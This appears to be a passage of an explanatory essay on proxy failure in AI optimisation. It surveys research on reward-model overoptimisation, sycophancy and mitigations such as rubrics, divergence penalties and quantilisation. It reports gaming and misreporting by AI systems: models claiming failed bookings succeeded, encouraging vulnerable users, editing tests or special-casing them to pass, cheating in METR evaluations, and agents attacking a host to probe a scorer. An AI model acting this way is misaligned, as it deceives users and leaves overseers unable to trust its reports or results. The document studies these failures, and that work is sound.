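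The gold score is only an indicator of a good answer. The experiment measured the gap between two reward models of similar design. Mistakes that both models made would have raised both scores, so the real quality of the answers may have peaked before the gold score did. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment also does not capture the gap between the labels people give and what people want.

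Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that these methods still over-optimise, and that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits them well. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length. The paper again used a proxy to measure quality, counting how often another language model, GPT-4, preferred the trained model's answers.

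Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable result depends on the amount of training data, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe by a simple rule. The main idea is that $M$ comparisons can mention at most $2M$ answers. They reveal nothing about any other answer, so the average result can be no better than the best of those $2M$. If the true scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain over the original model is at most

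$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the limit on divergence and $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given request. If $p$ is 1 and $K$ is not a constraint, the maximum gain is about 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. Five hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by just over a third.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then had them choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests. For the smallest proxy, growth with the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, while growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57.1 per cent. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so the result is better evidence that growth is slow than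 that it follows this exact curve. Randomly reversing a third of the labels made the fit only slightly worse.

Aouad and colleagues compare the task to choosing among normally distributed options using noisy comparisons, so selection on error may explain much of the limit on the peak, but it does not explain why scores later fall. In their theory, an ideal proxy gives each answer its expected true score given the comparisons, and maximising it does no harm. The reward models that developers train are less accurate. The experiment shares some limits with the earlier one, since its gold score also came from a reward model. It also selected from answers that a fixed model had already written, rather than training the model to write new ones.

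### Human approval

Gao and colleagues mention a well-known early case in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The people judging it increasingly approved of what they saw, even though the hand held nothing.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for the same problem in conversation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round of training, Williams and colleagues trained the model to produce more conversations like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated ones.

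In one setting, a user asks the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that she cannot see. If the model reports the error, she tends to give it a bad rating. Over several rounds, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of her trip. The indicator is her rating, and the good is that she has a ticket, or at least knows that she does not. Because the simulation made the booking fail, a false claim of success clearly raised the indicator without achieving the good.

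In another setting, users describe a harmful habit or impulse to a therapy chatbot. When all the users rated encouragement highly, the model learned to give it. Williams and colleagues then mixed these vulnerable users with users who rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while still advising the others properly. Someone checking fifty random conversations from that mix would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

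The indicator in the therapy conversations is again the rating, and the good is the user's well-being. The ratings might have failed because they responded to pleasant words, or because they captured a moment's satisfaction and left out the user's later life. If that satisfaction has some value in itself, the rating captured part of the user's well-being but omitted most of it; otherwise the rating was purely an indicator. Whether the satisfaction has value depends on which theory of well-being is right, which can't be determined from the data.

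It is unknown how often such behaviour would arise with real users. Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected trouble, and they wrote the vulnerable users' backgrounds to suggest that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made these users easier to recognise. They concede that another setting, in which users enjoy a harmful action and then rate the conversation highly, is unrealistic. A language model also judged most of the behaviour. The experiment does show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of users if their ratings reward it.

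In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and the update's other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

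Ratings can be good evidence, since, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a user may give a thumbs-up to an agreeable answer whether or not it helps her, so ratings can rise without the answers becoming more helpful. In its first statement, which a forum page titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This suggests that omission also played a part. OpenAI published no measurements that would separate the two explanations. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI has not reported a comparison of the same update with and without the new reward. Its account of the cause is therefore a plausible early assessment by the people who knew the system best, but not an experimental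 result.

According to the account, the company's standard evaluations generally looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the evaluations used to approve the release measured sycophancy. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just used as a reward signal in training. A hospital would make the same mistake if it trained its pain-relief system to raise comfort scores and then used those scores to check that patients were comfortable.

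### Test suites

Programmers test code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Passing the tests is an indicator that the code meets its specification. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks from two existing collections and altered the tests so that no correct program could pass. In one task, the right answer for a certain input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. In other tasks, they added a second test that contradicted the first. They told the models to follow the specification and not to change the tests, so a model could pass only by violating its instructions.

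OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection based on real software projects, when one expected value in the tests was wrong and no program could both pass and meet its specification. On short algorithmic problems from LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9 per cent. Some models mostly edited the tests, against instructions. Others also wrote programs that recognised a test and returned the output needed to pass it. The good-making feature here is that the program does what its specification asks, and each pass raised the indicator without it. Chance errors in the score cannot explain these passes, because a program that met its specification would have failed.

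These rates measure how often models cheat when they cannot succeed honestly, not how often they cheat at ordinary work. They also depend heavily on the wording of the instructions. On algorithmic problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92 per cent to 1 per cent when Zhong and colleagues told it to stop and report any flawed test. Their loosest instructions asked models both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, so a model had to disobey one of the requests. But this conflict does not fully explain the high rates, because GPT-5 still passed the tests more than 85 per cent of the time when the instructions did not mention passing.

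The more capable models in the study generally cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks, although the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Incompetence alone therefore does not explain the high rates, and the difference among the Claude models suggests that how developers train a model also affects how often it cheats.

Cheating of this kind makes it difficult to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than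 by any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard software. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

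The indicator is a passing result, and the good is a task completed within its rules. In the attempts that METR marked as cheating, the model got, or tried to get, a passing result without completing the task within its rules. The lowest estimate counts these attempts as failures, which may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the tasks honestly. Any cheating that METR missed would overstate the model's ability. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions in response to the company's review.

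In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of their hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to attack mainly because they were interested in how the test's scorer worked, not because they wanted to steal the answers. One would expect this of agents trying to get a passing score, whether or not they had the skill that the score was supposed to indicate. The finding does not by itself show which of the three failures occurred, and one incident cannot settle the dispute between Cohen and Turner over whether training generally produces systems that seek reward.

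Tests can also reject good work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that AI developers widely used to compare their models' programming skills. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138. Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct programs that used a different name failed. Other tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

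OpenAI selected these problems because a model often failed them, so the figure of 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole set. It represents 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the 500. If a model could pass those 82 problems only by luck or by knowing the answer, the highest legitimate score would be about 83.6 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent, which left very little room to measure further improvement. The same flaws would have mattered much less when the best models solved only a third of the problems, because most of their failures would have been on sound tests.

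GPT-5.2 nevertheless passed 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the problem description did not mention, but the model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. This material was evidently in their training data, because the problems come from public projects.

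For SWE-bench Verified, the indicator is the score and the good is the ability to repair unfamiliar software. A model that has seen the answers in advance can score higher without being any better at repairing software, even if no developer intended this. Buyers who choose the highest-scoring model will therefore also tend to choose one that has seen more of the answers. The audit does not show how much of any model's score came from seeing them.

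OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. But OpenAI later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of the new set's tasks were broken too. The Decoder reports that the best models' accuracy on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and that some models had copied the solution from a project's history instead of working it out. Part of the rise may be real progress, but these figures do not show how much. OpenAI's own models compete on both benchmarks, so it has an interest in how people interpret the scores, but its first audit includes examples that other programmers can check.

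### Learned goals

A system can also pursue an indicator even when its designers have rewarded the right thing. CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and co-authors described agents they had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. The agents received a reward only for reaching the coin. When the researchers placed the coin somewhere else, the agents often ran past it and carried on to the end of the level.

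In this game, getting the coin stands for the good, and reaching the end of the level was an indicator that the agent would get it. The new levels had the coin elsewhere, and the agents pursued the end of the level instead of the coin. This was not due to a flaw in the reward, which would have given them nothing for running past the coin. During training, an agent that sought the coin would have received the same rewards as one that sought the end of the level, so only levels with the coin in a different place could have distinguished them.

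The agents' behaviour does not fully reveal what they had learned to seek. They might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or just running to the right, and these possibilities would have been hard to tell apart on the original levels too. CoinRun agents are far simpler than current language models, which learn from much more varied material. The experiment therefore clearly shows that this can happen, but it is a poor guide to how often it happens in larger systems.

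### How often optimisation does harm

Published cases are a biased sample because researchers and companies have more reason to write about a model that lies about making bookings than about one that makes them. Williams and colleagues picked settings where they expected harm, and Zhong and colleagues built tasks that nobody could complete honestly. Those are sensible ways to study a failure, but they cannot show how common it is. To estimate that, researchers would have to sample many proxies before knowing how they will turn out.

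Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested proxy rewards in small artificial environments, such as grids with up to 14 squares on each side. For each environment, they generated a true reward at random and mixed it in different proportions with a second random reward to make a series of proxies. They then increased the optimisation pressure on each proxy step by step. Because they had defined the true reward themselves, they could calculate exactly how well each agent performed on it, whereas the gold score is itself a proxy for something else.

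The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. In the rest, there was no such fall, even at the highest pressure. The second reward acts as a random error added to the first, so the falls most closely resemble selection favouring error. However, the rewards in these environments are numbers attached to squares or states and do not represent anything good in itself, so the experiments cannot be used to compare indicators with good-making features.

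Karwowski and colleagues explain the results geometrically. An agent's total reward depends on how often it takes each action in each state, and the possible combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces. As pressure on the proxy increases, the agent's frequencies move through this solid until they reach a face, and must then move along it. Whether the true reward then falls depends on the direction of that movement.

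Whether a faulty proxy does harm can depend on the limits on an agent's choices. Suppose an agent spends $x$ hours on one task and $y$ hours on another, the true reward is $x + 2y$ and the proxy is $2x + y$. If the agent starts at zero and raises the proxy by the steepest route, it adds two hours of $x$ for every hour of $y$. With ten hours in total, it runs out at about $(6.7, 3.3)$, where the true reward is 13.3. It can then raise the proxy only by moving time from $y$ to $x$, and it ends at $(10, 0)$ with a true reward of 10. If it can instead spend up to ten hours on each task, with no limit on the total, it ends at $(10, 10)$, which also gives the highest possible true reward.

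The four proxies in five that produced no drop are not necessarily safe, because an agent's true reward may level off far below the best possible value without ever falling. On the other hand, Karwowski and colleagues count a drop of any size, so some of the drops in the 19.3 per cent may be trivial. The proportion also depends on the environments and proxies they chose to generate. In practice, designers usually choose a proxy that has correlated with the goal in the past, which should make harm less likely at low optimisation pressure, but they may all overlook the same way of raising the proxy without advancing the goal.

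The experiments with learned scores also include a good deal of harmless optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' main experiments, the gold score improved before it declined. A developer who happened to stop near the peak would have had a better model, seen no sign of proxy failure, and probably reported only that the training worked.

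## Choosing a proxy and limiting how hard it is pursued

A designer with a faulty proxy can replace it or limit how hard the system pursues it. With a better proxy, the easiest way for the system to raise the proxy's score is to produce the good.

### Scoring rules that induce real effort

Suppose a teacher wants her students to study but sees only their test and homework marks. A unit of studying adds 2 to each mark, a unit of cheating on the test adds 3 to the test mark, and a unit of copying homework answers adds 3 to the homework mark. If the grade depends on the test alone, cheating raises it most, and if it depends on homework alone, copying does. But if the teacher adds the two marks together, studying raises the grade most, by 4 per unit compared with 3 for cheating or copying.

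The example comes from *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018), which works out when a scoring rule can induce the effort an evaluator wants. To replace one unit of studying, the student needs two thirds of a unit of cheating and two thirds of a unit of copying, which together take more effort than studying. If studying added only 1 to each mark, replacing it would take two thirds of a unit in total, and no rule that rewards higher marks could get her to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any such rule can induce a given division of effort, a weighted sum of the marks can too. Whether such a rule exists depends only on these replacement rates. The student's total effort and her diminishing returns affect only the choice of weights.

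On the ward, a unit of treatment adds 1 to the comfort score and a unit of recording adds 3. Suppose the hospital also counts the telephone survey of discharged patients, but staff can now coach patients in what to tell the researcher. A unit of treatment adds 1 to the survey result and a unit of coaching adds 1.2. If the survey has three times the weight of the score, a unit of treatment adds 4 to the weighted sum, recording 3 and coaching 3.6. The system would therefore treat patients if it maximised this sum, though it would neglect them if it maximised either indicator alone. Any survey weight between two and five times that of the score would have the same effect. If a unit of coaching added 3 to the survey result, however, no weighting would favour treatment.

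Keeping the rule secret is not a robust alternative, because people can infer it from the decisions and insiders gain an advantage. A rule that nobody's behaviour can affect prevents gaming but removes any reason to improve. The model assumes that the evaluator knows what each kind of effort achieves and that people respond in the way that is best for them. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) considers people who may not understand the rule or what causes what.

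### Gaming and improvement

How would the hospital know that treatment relieves pain and coaching does not? Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, argue that nobody can design good incentives without answering questions of this kind. They write $Y$ for the quality that the decision-maker cares about and define the improvement that a rule $f$ brings about as

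$$I(f) = E[Y \text{ after people respond to } f] - E[Y].$$

A selection rule encourages improvement if the feature it rewards makes people better at what they are being selected for. Otherwise it encourages gaming. Suppose a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the policy may improve the applicants. If good engineers just tend to contribute more, applicants will contribute more without getting better at the job. The company's records could look the same in both cases.

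The proof starts from a hypothetical method that takes records and the effort needed to change each variable, and either returns a rule that brings improvement or correctly reports that none exists. Consider a case in which people can change their contributions without effort but cannot change anything else. The method will find a rule that raises skill if contributions cause skill, and will report that none exists if skill causes contributions. Its answer therefore reveals the direction of causation, and repeating the procedure settles the direction of every link between variables. Records alone cannot generally do this, so the method must have used other knowledge. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise the average of its effect. Miller and colleagues stress that good incentives are still possible, since experiments can supply the missing knowledge.

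It may seem to follow that a rule should reward only causes of the good. But the cost of each response matters too. In one of their examples, $X$ causes $Y$, $Y$ causes $Z$, and the rule rewards only $Z$. If changing $X$ and $Z$ together costs less than changing $Z$ alone, people change both. Suppose that raising $X$ by $a$ and $Z$ by $b$ costs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1.25a^2 - 1.5ab + 1.25b^2\right).$$

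A person who gains 1 for each unit of $Z$ then does best with $a = 0.75$ and $b = 1.25$, and $Y$ rises by 0.75. Without the middle term, she would not change $X$. A ward might resemble the first case if nurses could assess patients most easily while visiting them to give a dose.

Rewarding an indicator can also do harm without anyone cheating. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's discussion of a tool that estimates the risk to children partly from a family's use of public services. Parents may respond by avoiding food aid.

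### Reward models that ignore incidental features

A reward model raises the same problem, because its training data may contain many long answers that people liked for their accuracy. To separate such features, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use the test of varying one feature at a time in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. A language model lists attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

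To teach the reward model what to ignore, they pair two answers with an unrelated question. Neither answer is of any use there, so the training label is a tie. If the scores are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the model puts the probability that the first answer is better at

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}.$$

When two answers are tied, the target is one half, and the model can reach it only by scoring both answers equally, however much they differ in length or polish. The developers therefore do not need to list such incidental features in advance.

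On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, one model trained this way was right 87.8 per cent of the time. An ordinary reward model built on the same language model scored 81.2 per cent, and an earlier method for resisting incidental features scored 82.5. Most of the gain over the earlier method came from safety and reasoning questions. The new model was also more accurate on 21 of 23 kinds of superficial change, such as paraphrases and irrelevant text. The new method did somewhat worse than the earlier one on chat questions when built on some other language models.

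Srivastava and colleagues then used the reward models to choose among several answers. With 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred the new model's choice 45 per cent of the time and the ordinary model's 22 per cent, and the rest were ties. The margin was wider than with four answers, which is encouraging. But choosing among 32 answers optimises against a reward model much less strongly than reinforcement learning does, and GPT-4's preference is itself an indicator.

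Other attempts build the separation into the reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the model's internal representation into causal and non-causal parts and reports less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trains reward models to give the same score when an irrelevant feature changes, and also reports less bias towards long and sycophantic answers.

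The word "causal" can mislead here, because a feature such as flattery can cause people to approve of an answer without making the answer good. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the link between good attributes and the true reward would stay the same if other people did the labelling, but the link between flattery and approval might be just as stable. Their method excludes flattery only if the language model leaves it off the list of good attributes, which is a value judgement that the training data cannot confirm.

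### Rubrics

Developers can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for answering a particular question, instead of training a reward model to give one overall score. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used rubrics to train a small language model on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. On medical questions, the share rose from 39 to 65 per cent with the weak judge but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the strong one. Both judges made similar mistakes, such as crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

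A better judge did not fully solve the problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent when it judged without them. The panel's ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed as follows.

| Quality | Change after training |
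|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The judge's mistakes allowed the indicator to rise without an increase in the good it was meant to indicate. The losses in the table seem to come more from an objective that omits part of what matters. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight, while criteria for correctness or for avoiding faults carried 8.6 per cent. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could be tedious or subtly wrong. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. They ran each configuration only once and did not test whether different weights would help.

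Whether a rubric item is good-making depends on the goal. One medical item requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. Stating this clearly is part of a good answer if the goal is to explain pregnancy correctly, but if the goal is the reader's health, the statement is at most a cause of it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives another item, which rewards advice to consult a healthcare provider. A model can satisfy it by adding the same disclaimer to every answer, whether or not the reader needs it. Even when an item names a good-making feature, the judge's decision that an answer has it is only an indicator that it does.

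*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, so that the model never optimises exactly the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. Dropping criteria may make individual criteria harder to exploit, but it cannot add any that the rubric is missing.

### Staying close to known behaviour

If designers cannot remove every fault from a proxy, they can keep the system near behaviour for which the proxy works. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) make this precise using a base policy, which is a reference way of behaving, such as ordinary human driving. They call a proxy reward $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy yields less true reward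 than the base policy earns.

This use of "correlated" covers good-making features as well as indicators. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, the proxy for managing a pandemic omits the political cost of some decisions, so it is a subset proxy. The threshold for reward hacking also differs from the threshold for proxy failure. If true reward rises and then falls back but stays above that of the base policy, this definition does not count it as reward hacking. Under a stricter definition by Skalse and co-authors, a proxy is unhackable only if it is a rescaled version of the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues consider this too restrictive.

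Let $\Delta$ be a new policy's gain over the base policy in true reward, and $\tilde{\Delta}$ its gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde{\Delta} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions has moved from the old one:

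$$\chi^2 = E_{\text{new}}\left[\frac{\mu_{\text{new}}}{\mu_{\text{base}}} - 1\right],$$

where $\mu$ is how often a policy produces each combination of situation and action.

The bound holds because the standardised proxy is the sum of $r$ times the true reward and $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain on the remainder is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the rest of the proxy's gain must come from the true reward. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4 instead, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement.

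The bound suggests maximising the proxy reward minus a penalty,

$$J(\pi, \tilde{R}) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \tilde{\sigma}\sqrt{1 - r^2},$$

where $J(\pi, \tilde{R})$ is the average proxy reward of policy $\pi$ and $\tilde{\sigma}$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. A stronger correlation calls for a weaker penalty. Chi-squared divergence punishes rare behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence, which heavy-tailed errors can defeat. If a model gives an answer one time in a hundred that it would once have given one time in five billion, the KL divergence is about 0.17, but the chi-squared divergence is about 500,000.

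Their penalty covers the situations a policy leads to as well as its choice in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked similar to the base policy action by action, but over time it led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives single answers, the two ways of measuring divergence are equivalent.

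Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings. In the traffic simulation, the true goal was short journeys and the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, the system's cars blocked the slip roads so that traffic on the motorway could move freely. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions |
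|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all five settings, though a KL penalty on situations alone did better in the pandemic simulation. Training directly on the true reward in that simulation reached −2.65, so every penalty missed most of the possible improvement. The results also use the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers found by checking the true reward, and a hospital could not do that. For the chatbot, the "true" reward was a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that strong optimisation could exploit it too.

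Quantilisation, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, is a simpler way to stay near known behaviour. The system ranks the options that a trusted source might produce and picks one at random from a top fraction, such as the top hundredth. It therefore chooses any option at most 100 times as often as the source would. If one in 10,000 of experienced nurses' care plans would leave a patient needlessly unconscious, the system chooses such a plan at most one time in a hundred, whereas a maximiser would choose it every time if it scored highest. Over 100 patients, however, the chance that the quantilising system chooses at least one such plan could still reach 63 per cent.

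Choosing from the top fraction $q$ gives a chi-squared divergence of $1/q - 1$, so the bound also applies here. If the proxy is normally distributed and has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, choosing from the top tenth guarantees a true gain of about 0.5 standard deviations. For the top hundredth, the bound is negative, so it guarantees no gain. Both methods need a good starting point, which a hospital that currently treats pain poorly may not have.

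### Stopping early and changing the proxy

A designer who cannot say how good an outcome is may still notice whether things are getting better or worse. Neth describes "chill optimization", in which people pursue their best proxy until true utility starts to fall, then look for a better one. Karwowski and colleagues suggest a similar way to stop reinforcement learning early.

Neth considers this plausible for public policy but doubts that people can generally tell when a proxy is failing. Some harms appear late. A natural disaster or an adversary may also lower true utility while the optimisation is still helping. True utility may even fall from the first step of optimisation, so that stopping can only limit the loss. For AI, the strategy also requires a system that lets people switch it off, which Neth thinks is probably easier to arrange than an ideal proxy.

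Mahmoud and colleagues found a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They sample answers from the model with the rubric in its instructions, then compare how likely the model is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The signal to stop comes when training no longer narrows the gap between the two likelihoods. In each of the four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judge's scores did not show when to stop. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. However, both the signal and the panel's scores depended on the rubric, so the signal may miss harm to something the rubric leaves out.

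Designers can also change the proxy during optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose calculating how much true utility would change if slightly more of the available resources went to each feature. The proxy always includes the features for which this change is largest and smallest, while the others stay fixed. Given Compactness, this process converges to the best feasible state. Neth objects that the method requires people to measure every feature and its effect on true utility, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. His example has only two features, happiness and beauty, so the proxy would have to include both from the start.

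Less ambitious methods revise an existing proxy. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises a rubric in response to the model's errors during training but preserves the requirements that the original was meant to express. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy reward and proves, under its assumptions, that a policy optimised for the corrected reward does no worse than a reference policy. Designers can also require good results on several proxies, but Neth points out that all of them may omit the same feature.

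He also rejects the suggestion, based on decision theory, that a system needs only consistent preferences. The theory shows that an agent with such preferences maximises some utility function, but it places no limit on what that function is, so a perfectly consistent system could still kill everyone.

### Checks that nobody optimises

An indicator may remain useful if nobody tries to raise it. *Rubric Dropout* uses this idea to measure reward hacking. Every 20 training steps, the judge that supplies the reward and a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same answers. Only the first judge's grades affect training, so a widening gap between the two scores suggests reward hacking.

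A separate check works only if its weaknesses differ from those of the proxy. Mahmoud and colleagues used judges from three families but could not rule out the possibility that these judges shared mistakes with the training judge. On the ward, a second nurse who asks the same question after the same dose will repeat the error in the chart. A telephone call a week later at least removes the effect of asking at that point after the dose.

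Developers can also optimise a check without meaning to. Suppose a faulty system has a one in twenty chance of passing a safety check by luck. If developers adjust and retest the system without fixing the fault, the chance of at least one pass in twenty independent attempts is 64 per cent. By continuing until a version passes, they select for passing the check, even though it was never part of the reward. They can reduce this problem by limiting the number of attempts and keeping a separate check for the final decision.

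### When an indicator is the better target

A system that maximises perfectly measured comfort will sedate a patient if it can, because alertness is not part of its objective. Suppose the hospital asks it to maximise the patient's own rating of her day, which an independent nurse collects each evening, recording a missing answer as zero. The rating is only an indicator, but it depends on both comfort and alertness, since an unconscious patient cannot answer. If the system controls only the dose, maximising the rating will probably produce better results than maximising perfectly measured comfort. If it can also talk patients into giving high ratings, this advantage may disappear.

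This is not a contradiction because, as Bales argued, what makes acts right is a separate question from how to decide what to do. An act-utilitarian holds that an act is right if it has the best consequences, but she may do more good by following simple rules than by calculating consequences before every act. Similarly, alertness and comfort can be what makes a patient's day good even if the best instruction for the system mentions neither.

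But a person who follows a rule of thumb can usually set it aside when it plainly defeats its purpose, while a system whose whole objective is the rule has no reason to do so. Neth accordingly argues that deciding by maximising a fixed measure is often self-defeating in the long run. He applies this to cost-benefit analysis and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. His argument is about how to decide, so it does not refute the view that an act is right because it has the best consequences.

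### What better measurement is worth

Neth compares a proxy with the true goal by means of two losses. If $s^*$ is the state that maximises the proxy and $s_0$ is the starting state, they are

$$\ell_1 = \max_{s} u(s) - u(s^*) \quad \text{and} \quad \ell_2 = u(s_0) - u(s^*).$$

The ideal loss, $\ell_1$, is the utility people give up by maximising the proxy instead of true utility, and the actual loss, $\ell_2$, is what they give up compared with doing nothing. In his example with happiness and beauty, the best state has a utility of 6.64 and maximising happiness, the proxy, leads to 4.25, so the ideal loss is about 2.4. The actual loss is 1.75 from a start at $(3, 3)$ and −0.25 from $(2, 2)$, where maximising the proxy is slightly better than doing nothing.

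If finding and maximising the true utility function uses up $c$ units of utility, doing so beats maximising the proxy only if $c$ is less than the ideal loss. When $c = 2$, people end with 4.64, compared with 4.25 under the proxy. Someone who starts at $(3, 3)$ already has 6, so they would do better to stay there. For them, finding and maximising the true function is worthwhile only if $c$ is less than 0.64.

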